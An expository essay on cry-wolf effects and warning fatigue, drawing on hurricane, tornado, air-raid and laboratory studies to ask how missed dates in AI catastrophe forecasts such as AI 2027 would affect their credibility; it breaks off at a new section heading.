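# Cry-wolf effects and the credibility cost of dated AI doom predictions

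## What is a cry-wolf effect, and when has a dated AI warning failed?

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe also name a year. One much-debated example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and more cheaply. The story then splits into two versions. In one, OpenBrain slows down and humans remain in control. In the other, the race continues, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, which *AI 2027* defines as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. According to The Independent's summary, that version ends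 with AI wiping out humanity at the start of the next decade.

Parts of the press treated the title of *AI 2027* as a deadline. *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". When Kokotajlo published later dates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project objected, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that its members had never been confident of 2027. Then, on 10 November 2026, the group moved its forecast earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that the group now thinks AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive during 2027. If no such AI has arrived by the start of 2028, many people will say that the AI forecasters cried wolf. Whether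 that would be fair depends on what counts as a false alarm and on exactly what the forecasters claimed.

### False alarms, misses and the cry-wolf effect

Researchers who study disaster warnings sort outcomes by two questions: did someone warn, and did the event happen?

| | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned of it | Hit | False alarm |
| Nobody warned of it | Miss | Correct silence |

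A warning is a hit if the event happens and a false alarm if it doesn't. An event that comes without a warning is a miss. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, includes a hit and a false alarm. The hit was in October 2012, when the United States National Weather Service warned residents in the path of Hurricane Sandy, which went on to kill 285 people across seven countries. The false alarm was on 13 January 2018, when people across Hawaii received an emergency alert for a danger that never came.

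The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. If a weather office issues 100 tornado warnings in a year and 70 of them bring no tornado, its ratio is 70%. The ratio uses only the top row of the table, so an office can improve it by warning less often, but it will usually miss more tornadoes as a result. A high ratio may even be sensible when a miss kills people and a false alarm sends them to the cellar for an hour.

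The boundaries between the boxes are less firm than the table suggests. If a tornado touches down ten kilometres from a warned house, the weather office counts a hit, but the householder may well remember a false alarm. An event like this, which nearly happened or happened nearby, is usually called a close call. Mackie reports that members of the public vary widely in what they understand by "false alarm". People will disagree about AI warnings in the same way. Suppose that 2027 ends with AI systems doing most of the research at one company and nobody harmed. Some people will count that as a hit for *AI 2027*, some as a close call, and others as proof that the danger was imaginary.

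A cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people less likely to trust or respond to later warnings. The name comes from Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises the alarm for fun until the villagers stop coming, and then a real wolf arrives. The fable is an imperfect model for sincere forecasters who get it wrong, because the boy lies and the villagers learn that he is dishonest, not just mistaken.

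Under this definition, false alarms must cause the weaker response. People ignore warnings for many reasons, and residents who don't evacuate after three false alarms might have stayed put without them. Warning fatigue is a separate effect, in which attention or response weakens after many warnings, whether or not they were false. A town that receives ten accurate flood warnings in a month could suffer from it. Shortly before Sandy made landfall, a news article quoted a resident who had heard "the big one" announced too often: "I'm afraid people will tune out because of all the false alarms before". This is the cry-wolf hypothesis, but it is also a guess about what other people will do, and confirming it takes data on their behaviour.

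A false alarm might change any of three things, which the data would have to measure. The first is belief in the next warning, meaning how likely the listener thinks the next event is to happen. The second is trust in the source, meaning how competent and honest the listener thinks the forecaster is. The third is protective action, such as evacuating, buying insurance or voting for a safety law.

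Trust in a forecaster, belief in the danger and willingness to act can change separately. A man who considers the weather office alarmist may still go down to the cellar, because the walk takes a minute and a tornado could kill him. His neighbour may trust the office completely but stay upstairs because she has no way to move her animals. Mackie, citing the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, notes that people who acted on a false alarm can also feel foolish and think they have lost face. That embarrassment could deter them next time even if they believe the warning. With AI, a legislator might decide that Kokotajlo is bad at predicting dates and still think superintelligence is just as dangerous as before. Another might believe everything he says and do nothing. So after a false alarm, neither a fall in surveyed trust nor a poor evacuation rate establishes the other.

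### Timelines, median dates and scenarios

AI forecasters rarely have one date in mind. Their "timeline" is a probability distribution over when AI will reach some milestone. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among the coming years, usually keeping some for "much later" and "never". A common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work as well as people can.

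Most of the confusion comes from two summaries of such a distribution, the modal year and the median date. The modal year is the most likely year. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. Her modal year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, when the running total (25, 40, 52) passes 50%. A reporter who writes that she "predicts AGI in 2027" gives her most likely year but omits that she sees a 75% chance of AGI not arriving that year.

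*AI 2027* was named after its modal year at publication, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared the old modal year with newer medians and so overstated how far the forecasts had moved. The arithmetic is right, but the group was partly responsible for the misreading, because it chose the title and, by its own admission, had not reported the old medians very prominently. The foreword's note that 2027 was only the modal year dates from November 2025, seven months after publication.

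A scenario is one detailed story of how events could go, and it need not match the author's median forecast. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%. This is why AI 2027 could offer a best guess and also call it "one of many possible futures". In its story, Chinese spies steal an AI model in February 2027. If that theft didn't happen, it would do little to weaken the forecast about AI capabilities.

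Although the story is called a scenario, readers may fairly hold the authors to its general course and speed, if not to details such as the spies, because the authors said their goal was predictive accuracy and invited people to check later who had been right. By contrast, the same group's later *AI 2040: Plan A* makes no forecast for the year in its title. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a proposal, not a prediction of what will happen.

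Treating 2027 as a deadline, as the headlines did, means claiming that the event will almost certainly have happened by then. A modal year, a median date or a scenario doesn't imply that, but readers often add the certainty themselves.

### The parts of a dated warning

A dated prediction is a claim that an event will happen by a specific time, or has a stated probability of happening by then. To know what would count against the prediction, readers need the event, the date, the probability, any conditions, and who made it.

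It is easy to mistake which event a warning's date refers to. *AI 2027* puts superintelligence in 2027 and human extinction around 2030, so even someone who read the racing version as a literal prophecy would have no grounds to call the extinction part false on 1 January 2028.

Two warnings from September 2026 concerned the same event but differed in date, probability and speaker. Fortune (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) publicly agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, or by about 2036. Coxon gave no probability, so human survival would not contradict his "could". He was also describing what other people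 believe, whereas the head of alignment gave his own estimate. If people survive to 2031, it is not obvious whose reputation should suffer, and a public that lumps "AI experts" together may trust all of them less.

Organisations' predictions can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic had for some time been predicting AGI, or something close to it, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers what probability the company meant, since wording such as "we expect" suggests more than 50% but other statements read differently. Without that probability, nobody can judge how serious the error would be if early 2027 passed without such a system.

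When people repeat a forecast, the part they are most likely to drop is its condition. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They leave that assumption out of their post's title, which states that the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress once AI improves AI) looks set for 2027 after all.

### When the date passes, and when it does not count

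Suppose a forecaster says, with 99% confidence and no conditions, that AI will have killed most people by the end of 2027. If most people are alive on 1 January 2028, the prediction has clearly failed. The forecaster gave that outcome a 1% chance, so unless they were extraordinarily unlucky, their reasoning was flawed and they should lose credibility.

If the claim was 10%, the forecaster gave the world a 90% chance of surviving. When the world survives, the warning is still a false alarm in the sense of the table, because the event did not come, but it is no evidence of a blunder. Mackie compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which was not a mistake merely because the house never burned. But insurers know from many houses how often fires occur, and nobody has a stock of comparable worlds from which to check a 10% chance of AI catastrophe. Many failed warnings would still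 count against a forecaster, even at low probabilities. If 10% were the right probability for each of fifty unrelated warnings, the chance that none came true would be about half of one percent.

In other cases the forecaster changes the date before it arrives. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for the full automation of coding more than a year earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A revision is neither a hit nor a false alarm. Forecasters should change their numbers when evidence comes in, and a record with moves in both directions looks more like a response to evidence than one where the date is always postponed just before it arrives. Suspicion of repeated postponement is reasonable, because someone who postpones every year never has to face a result.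 But postponing doesn't erase the earlier claim, so a forecaster who was 99% sure of 2027 and withdrew the claim in 2026 was still wrong, though they deserve some credit for noticing early.

The remaining case is a forecast whose condition was never met. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in 2027, the November forecast does not apply, much as a bet on a cancelled match is void. Forecasters could abuse this condition too, because "substantial" is vague and they could later count a modest pause as the slowdown. The warning might also itself have caused the slowdown and so look unnecessary, which people call the preparedness paradox.

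Of these four situations, only the expired near-certain claim is a plain failure. An uneventful 2027 would bear differently on each statement from the group behind *AI 2027*. It would contradict the scenario's central course, but it would be unsurprising given the group's April 2025 medians, both of which were later than 2027. If nobody had slowed development down, it would count more heavily against the forecast of November 2026, because "likely" means better than even. It would be weak evidence about the same post's 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, because odds that close to even fit either result.

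### Why an AI catastrophe is not like a storm

Most of what researchers know about false alarms comes from recurring hazards such as tornadoes. A weather office can compare hundreds of tornado warnings with what followed, calculate its false alarm ratio and adjust its threshold for issuing warnings. Residents can make a similar but rougher comparison from memory.

Nobody can use a false alarm ratio to judge warnings of human extinction. If such a warning came true, no one would be left to record it, so among extinction warnings whose date has passed, the ratio that living people observe is always 100%. It would be 100% even if the forecasters were excellent and the world had been lucky. The fact that every such warning has been wrong so far is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence about the next one. People could observe a catastrophe that left survivors, but one or two cases would still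 be too few to give a usable ratio.

Forecasters can be scored on the developments they predict before the catastrophe itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's claims for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, but its claims were concrete enough for others to check. Such grades are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but they leave open whether a superintelligence would turn on people, which is the part of the warning that people find frightening.

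## Do people ignore hurricane, tornado and air-raid warnings after false alarms?

Forecasters and emergency officials have long suspected that false alarms make the public complacent, but researchers have rarely managed to test this on people facing real warnings, and their results differ. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods reported no cry-wolf effect, while several newer studies of tornado warnings did report one. The results differ partly because some researchers recorded what residents did, some asked what they would do, and others counted deaths.

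### Two evacuations of the South Carolina coast

In 1996, the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, first for Hurricane Bertha and later for the stronger Hurricane Fran. The two orders were almost identical and covered every barrier island and beachfront property in the state. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, and South Carolina suffered mostly wind damage. So when the second order came, residents knew that the first evacuation had proved unnecessary.

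*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter ran less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. Their team stopped residents at the entrances of grocery and discount stores in Hilton Head (128 interviews) and Myrtle Beach (143) and asked what they had done during Fran and the earlier Hurricane Bertha. Of those interviewed, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

The rise alone doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Fran was the more dangerous storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha had never happened. Dow and Cutter had no comparison group of people who faced Fran without having lived through Bertha. But they found that 76% of residents made the same choice both times. If the same people answered for both storms, a rough calculation suggests that about 39% left twice, 37% stayed twice, 21% left only for Fran and 3% left only for Bertha. Only those 3%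 fit the cry-wolf pattern, and some of them may have had other reasons for staying during Fran. On Hilton Head, for example, which has a single road off the island, a large traffic jam formed during the Bertha evacuation.

The team also asked residents whether they would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended and 21% said no. A few of those who said no blamed the recent storms, and one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". But more of them thought their home was safe. 81% of this group had stayed put for both Bertha and Fran, so most of them can't have learned to refuse from Bertha's false alarm, since they had already ignored the order for Bertha.

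The effect on trust is harder to judge. In a closing note, Dow concludes that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, even though people's decisions about leaving had hardly changed. The evidence for that loss is thin. Among residents who said "it depends", fewer than 2% said their decision would depend on orders from the governor or local officials. When residents ranked sources by reliability, the governor's office scored about 6–8% and the Weather Channel, a television station, 15–18%. But the team asked about both storms only after Fran, so it had no score from before the false alarms. Dow also states in the main list of conclusions that the evacuations did not dramatically change which sources people found reliable. Residents may have preferred to judge the storm for themselves from television and the early web, as many told the interviewers they did.

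Later research suggests that official orders still matter to people in a hurricane's path. Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, pooled 38 studies of responses to actual hurricane warnings and 11 of responses to hypothetical ones, and found that official warnings were consistently linked to evacuation. Wong, Shaheen and Walker, studying Hurricane Irma in Florida, found that having evacuated before also helped to predict who left. But a measure of past evacuation would reveal little about false alarms if it combined families who came home to a wrecked house with those who came home to an intact one, since they learned different things from leaving.

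### Tornado warnings, most of which are false alarms

Researchers have far more false alarms to study with tornadoes. The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a specific area and period, and counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there in that time. Trainor and colleagues put the national false alarm ratio at 74% over five years, using records up to January 2014. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) put it at 75% in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. If false alarms make people less responsive to any kind of warning, they should do so for tornado warnings.

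The false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings varies across the country. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in casualty records from 1986 to 2004. Using a regression to hold other factors constant, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between an area's ratio and the average, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

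The national false-alarm ratio fell during those years, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall reduced deaths by 4–11% and injuries by 4–13%. But warning less often to reduce false alarms also means more missed tornadoes and shorter notice. They found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, which suggests that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

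Casualty records don't show whether the victims had heard a warning, or whether they ignored it because of earlier false alarms. According to Trainor and colleagues, Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that their measure of people's behaviour is indirect. Some feature of a region could also raise both its false-alarm ratio and its casualties. If tornadoes are harder to confirm in hilly, wooded country, for example, forecasters there may issue more false alarms, and residents may also have more trouble seeing a tornado coming. Simmons and Sutter got similar results when they calculated the ratio over different areas and time spans, so the effect is unlikely to result from their choice of definition, but a lasting difference between regions could still explain it.

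Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done during severe weather. They picked 17 events between 2008 and 2010, telephoned random households in the affected places within about a month, and completed 804 interviews. They then compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio, averaged over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, and the link was strongest for taking shelter.

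Their regression coefficients, in log-odds per percentage point of the county's ratio, were −0.020 for any protective action and −0.049 for sheltering. If one county's ratio is 60% and another's is 70%, the odds that a resident takes any protective action rather than none are about 18% lower in the second county. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing are about 39% lower. If 50 people shelter for every 50 who do nothing in the first county, about 38 would shelter for every 62 who do nothing in the second.

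That is a large difference, and Trainor and colleagues believed it was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarm ratios affect protective behaviour. They also urged significant caution, which is warranted because only 11% of the households they called gave an interview. Because the survey used landlines, 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those places. Judging by the published fit statistics, the two regressions used only about 370 and 320 of the 804 interviews, presumably because many people skipped a question.

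The more serious weakness is that the 804 people lived in only 17 places, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare. The tornadoes ranged from the weakest category to the second strongest. Two of the events were false alarms, and a tornado hit the Bronx without a warning. The regressions didn't adjust for any of these differences. If the counties with high ratios happened to get the weaker storms, their residents may have stayed put because the sky looked harmless.

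Lim and colleagues found no such link in a larger sample of 4,162 respondents from four surveys in the southeastern United States. They compared the answers with county records and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings issued there predicted whether people took protective action. These results are evidence against both a cry-wolf effect and warning fatigue.

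Lim and colleagues found that respondents who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Respondents who believed tornado alerts were accurate were also more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely have stronger opinions on both subjects and also shelter more often. The researchers concluded that worries about false alarms making the public complacent may be overblown.

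According to Trainor and colleagues, *False alarms and missed events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) links both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to hypothetical future tornadoes. If so, a weather office that warns less often to protect its reputation may still damage it by missing tornadoes.

In their own interviews, Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms. But it is hard to tell whether people lose trust because they notice false alarms or overlook false alarms because they already trust the forecaster. Surveys about AI forecasters will have the same problem, because people who already distrust a forecaster are likely to be the quickest to call a missed date a false alarm. In the telephone interviews, trust did not significantly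 predict who had taken protective action.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Phone-location data let researchers see what people do without asking them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government coordinated the development of a smartphone app that warned people when an air attack threatened their area. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022, using location signals from 17 million devices, which covered about 60% of the country's connected population.

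The team compared how far phones moved in the minutes before and after each alert. Movement was not unusual before an alert but rose sharply immediately afterwards, as it would if people were hurrying to shelter. Because the change came so soon after the alert, few other explanations are plausible. But the reaction weakened as the war went on, and was much smaller from July to September than in the spring.

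Finding shelter closer by probably doesn't explain why people responded less to later alerts. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested this with the phones' altitude readings. In the early months, phones dropped in altitude after an alert, which suggests that their owners were going underground. Later, altitude hardly changed, so people had not simply switched to sheltering in their basements. The "rule of two walls", which means sheltering indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the street, probably doesn't explain the decline either. People could follow it at home, but the response fell just as much among phones that were at least 100 metres from home or already moving, whose owners were in a poor position to use the rule.

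Van Dijcke and colleagues then tested for a cry-wolf effect. For each alert, they calculated how often recent alerts in the same area had been false alarms, and split the sample at the median. If people were learning to ignore alerts because of false alarms, the response should have declined less where alerts had been more accurate. It declined about as much in both groups, whether the team counted false alarms over the previous 14, 7 or 3 days.

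Time under alert made more difference. Van Dijcke and colleagues totaled the time each area had spent under alert over the previous three weeks. Early in the war, people responded about equally whether that total was high or low. In later months, the response fell further in areas that had spent longer under alert. The researchers attribute the decline to "alert fatigue", so the study supports warning fatigue rather than a cry-wolf effect.

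Even the evidence for fatigue is incomplete. The team measured exposure by duration, so it did not show that the number of alerts wore people down. It describes the extra decline among people exposed to longer alerts as marginal. Areas with long alerts may also have differed in other ways, and people may have grown used to the war itself, which would have weakened their response even if alerts had been rarer.

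The decline in people's response to alerts probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues used the relationship between movement and casualties early in the war to estimate that responses to the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35–45% of the number recorded. They also estimate that 8–15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as strongly as they did at first. Both estimates assume that moving after an alert protected people about as well later in the war as it had at the start.

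However, people responded more strongly to some alerts. Around certain days of public remembrance, the government issued special nationwide warnings based on highly credible intelligence about Russian operations. On those days, people responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts than to similar alerts in the same period. Their routines may also have been different, so the special warnings may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that a tired public can respond again when officials give it a new and specific reason. If warnings about AI work in a similar way, constant repetition could weaken them before any predicted date has passed, but fresh evidence could restore some of the attention.

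### Why the results conflict

Listing what each team measured explains some of the disagreement.

| Researchers | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | One unnecessary evacuation before the next order | Reported evacuation | No clear cry-wolf effect |
| Simmons and Sutter | Recorded local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
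| Trainor and colleagues | Recorded county ratio | Reported action in a recent event | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a recent event | No significant link |
| Lim and colleagues | Recorded county ratio | Protective action, from surveys | No link |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Protective action, from surveys | More action among people who perceived more false alarms |
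| Van Dijcke and colleagues | Recorded rate in recent days | Phone movement | Similar decline at high and low rates |

The two studies that found harm both used recorded false-alarm ratios, but most people have little idea what those ratios are. Trainor and colleagues asked residents to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 for "never" to 10. Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the recorded ratio in most areas was above 50%. Some answers may have been low because many respondents had just seen a warning come true. But Lim and colleagues also found that people thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and that perceived and recorded ratios were uncorrelated.

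This ignorance is understandable, because the Weather Service does not announce afterwards that a warning was false. A woman who spends twenty minutes in her cellar may never learn whether a tornado touched down. But her ignorance is a problem for the cry-wolf explanation, because the villagers in the fable stopped coming only after they had seen that there was no wolf. If a high recorded false-alarm ratio does weaken people's responses, it may do so through habits they can't put into words. Or the ratio may be correlated with something else about the county that affects how people respond, such as its weather or its housing.

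Lim and colleagues studied only the Southeast, which removes some of these differences because people there have similar weather and buildings. But false-alarm ratios may also vary less within one region, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Their null result is therefore hard to compare with the national casualty figures. A better test would follow the same households for years, through false alarms, hits and misses, and check whether their behaviour changed after each one. Trainor and colleagues call for research of this kind.

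Another source of conflict is the difference between what people intend and what they do. Ripberger and colleagues asked about hypothetical tornadoes. People risk nothing by telling a telephone interviewer that they would ignore the next siren, and they may act differently when a tornado is near. But this difference doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Dow asked people what they had actually done, as did Trainor and colleagues, and the two studies reached different conclusions.

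The researchers and the public may also disagree about which warnings were false. Bertha and Fran both struck the neighbouring state, so someone in Myrtle Beach could reasonably have seen them as close calls that justified the evacuation. In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes and colleagues (2007) proposed a model that places the accuracy of warnings on a continuum instead of in four separate categories.

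Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm. About 41% described a warning that was reasonable when forecasters issued it, such as one for "a funnel cloud that never touched down". Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of these people spoke of forecasters lying to them. Roughly 7% described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. A county could therefore have a high official false-alarm ratio while many residents felt the forecasters had done their job. These definitions did not significantly predict who took protective action, but the interviewers had not designed their questions to test that.

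For AI forecasters, whether a warning was reasonable may matter as much as the missed date. A legislator who thinks a forecast for 2027 was sensible given the evidence in 2026 has less reason to hold the missed date against the forecaster than one who thinks the forecast was invented to attract attention.

The field studies make it likely that false alarms sometimes weaken responses to tornado warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and regional differences could explain some or all of it. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is even weaker for hurricanes and air raids. None of these researchers found a population that had stopped responding altogether because of false alarms. Nor did any of them reliably measure trust in the same people before and after a false alarm, so they could have missed a loss of credibility among people who kept taking shelter.

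This evidence also offers only limited reassurance to anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe. The people in these studies had good reason to think the danger was real. About three-quarters of the residents in the South Carolina survey had dealt with a hurricane threat before, roughly one tornado warning in four comes true, and Ukrainians could see the damage from earlier attacks. Each real event gives people a reason to take the next warning seriously. Warnings of human extinction can never have a record of coming true, so repeated false alarms might damage them more than they damage weather warnings.

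## Why would false alarms weaken a warning, and what do experiments show?

The field studies mostly record whether people responded, so they can't show why some people stop responding. The reason matters a good deal for AI forecasters. If a missed date makes people doubt only the forecaster who named it, other forecasters can carry on warning, but if it makes people doubt the danger itself, one forecaster's mistake makes everyone's warnings about AI less believable.

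### Five ways a false alarm could weaken the next warning

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a false alarm in Carnation, a Washington State town of about 2,000 people downstream of a large dam. In July 2020, a siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents fled or sat in traffic, at least one of them expecting to drown, until they learned that a crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. One resident says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and the mayor says nobody joins him when he drives up to the evacuation site. Their reluctance could have several causes, and each implies something different about how they would respond to a new source of warnings or a warning about a new hazard.

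Residents may have learned that the event is rarer than they thought. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews evidence that people judge a chance event less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they read a description of it. After eight sirens and no flood, a resident may conclude that the dam is sound. She would then discount a warning about the dam from anyone, including an agency with a perfect record, but she would take an earthquake warning as seriously as before. The false alarms contribute little to this effect, since years without a flood would have reassured her even if the siren had never sounded. Similarly, if 2027 passes without an AI disaster, people could become less worried about AI whether or not anyone had predicted one for that year.

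Alternatively, residents may have decided that the siren's operators are incompetent. Their opinion of the dam would not change, so a sheriff at the door could still persuade them to leave. But they might doubt the same operators' warning about contaminated drinking water if they thought it required similar skills. An AI forecaster who misses a date could similarly lose credibility on other questions without hurting the credibility of forecasters who use different methods.

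Suspicion about motives would probably do wider damage. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, recounts a version of Aesop's fable in which the boy is honest. He sees a wolf each time, but the noise of the approaching villagers scares it away, and they conclude there never was one. In the usual version, the villagers know he lied, so they have no reason to believe him about fires or floods either. They may also distrust a new shepherd if he seems to have the same reason to lie. If people suspect an AI company of issuing warnings to make its products sound powerful, they will probably suspect its competitors too.

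Habituation means that people react less to something the more often it recurs, and it can happen whatever they think of the dam or its operator. It therefore produces warning fatigue rather than a cry-wolf effect. An unfamiliar voice or a new kind of signal should restore attention, whatever the hazard. This fits the evidence from Ukraine, where people responded more strongly to alerts on days when the government had issued special warnings.

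People may also resent the money or effort they wasted on a false alarm. In one of LeClerc's early experiments, participants followed a computer's advice for an average of only three rounds before abandoning it, and he thinks they probably felt they were wasting money. Resentment should affect only people who acted on the earlier warning. It should make them reluctant to repeat the same sacrifice, whatever the hazard and whoever issues the warning, but it would hardly matter for precautions that take little money or effort. The South Carolina survey counts against a strong version of this idea, because few of the people who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha stayed home for Hurricane Fran.

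### Cancelled electric shocks

Researchers need to control the alarms to tell these explanations apart. Much of the later research builds on laboratory experiments that Breznitz reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it, which made the threat a false alarm. In one version, volunteers received three warnings in the three minutes before the shock was due. They could protect themselves at any point in that time, and most of those who did acted immediately after the first warning.

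Breznitz recorded both fear and protective behaviour to find out whether false alarms could affect one without the other. Because people tended to decide so early, he next used his instructions to vary how long they had to decide. According to Nautilus, he found overall that perceived trustworthiness fell with every false alarm.

Fear is an imperfect measure of belief, however. In a related study, Hess and Breznitz used heart rate to measure fear in 96 people who waited six minutes for an unavoidable shock. Half of them also had to do a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. They relaxed when the task ended, and their heart rates indicated less fear than those of the people who had only waited, although both groups had equal reason to expect the shock. So a calmer heartbeat after a false alarm doesn't establish that someone has stopped believing the warnings.

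Cancelled shocks also differ from failed forecasts because the experimenter controlled the shock. A volunteer who notices that the experimenter keeps cancelling shocks learns something about the experimenter's intentions. Weather forecasters don't control tornadoes, so people who see a forecast fail learn about the forecaster's knowledge.

### Deciding when to salt the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested false alarms from a source that had no control over the event. Psychology students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads bare cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. At those prices, salting saves money in the long run whenever the chance of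 freezing is above 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

Each night, a computer program advised the students to salt if the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the student. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing, while a control group saw the temperature forecast and got no advice. LeClerc, who describes the experiment in his dissertation, tested 388 students. He excluded 34 because they salted every night or because their own temperature estimates were far from everyone else's.

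In the table, trust is the students' rating of the forecasts from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). The compliance score compares how often students did what the program advised with how often the control group happened to make the same choice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference. In the last two columns, the first number is for students who saw only the advice and the second is for those who also saw the probability.

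| Chance of freezing at which the program recommends salt | Nights with a recommendation | False alarm ratio | Missed freezes | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

False alarms weakened the response. With both kinds of forecast pooled, trust rose from 2.33 at the highest false alarm ratio to 2.76 at the lowest, a little under half a standard deviation. Compliance rose from 1.05 to 1.16 when the program's threshold went from 10% to 20%. These effects are modest, and even at the higher threshold, students matched the advice only 16% more often than people who had never seen it.

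Cutting false alarms further soon stopped helping. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. At 40%, compliance fell back to about 1.00. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes put people off. But the compliance score also covers nights when the program advised against salting. With a 40% threshold, much of that advice was bad, because it meant not salting on nights with a one-in-three chance of freezing. Some students may have recognized the bad advice and ignored it. Students' trust hardly changed, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the drop in compliance.

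Stating the probability helped more than cutting false alarms. With the 20% threshold, students who saw the probability complied more often than those who saw only the advice. They also reported more trust, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The average expected cost of their decisions was $991 a night, compared with about $1,050 for students who saw only the advice. Following the program's advice every night would have cost $920 a night.

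Telling people a small probability can make them less likely to take a worthwhile precaution. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting roads made financial sense once the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw it salted less than people who saw only a temperature, perhaps because the chance sounded too low to act on. Adding explicit advice to salt improved their decisions. A forecast of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe could cause the same problem, because a 10% chance may justify expensive precautions yet reassure many people.

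### Ten seasons of warnings

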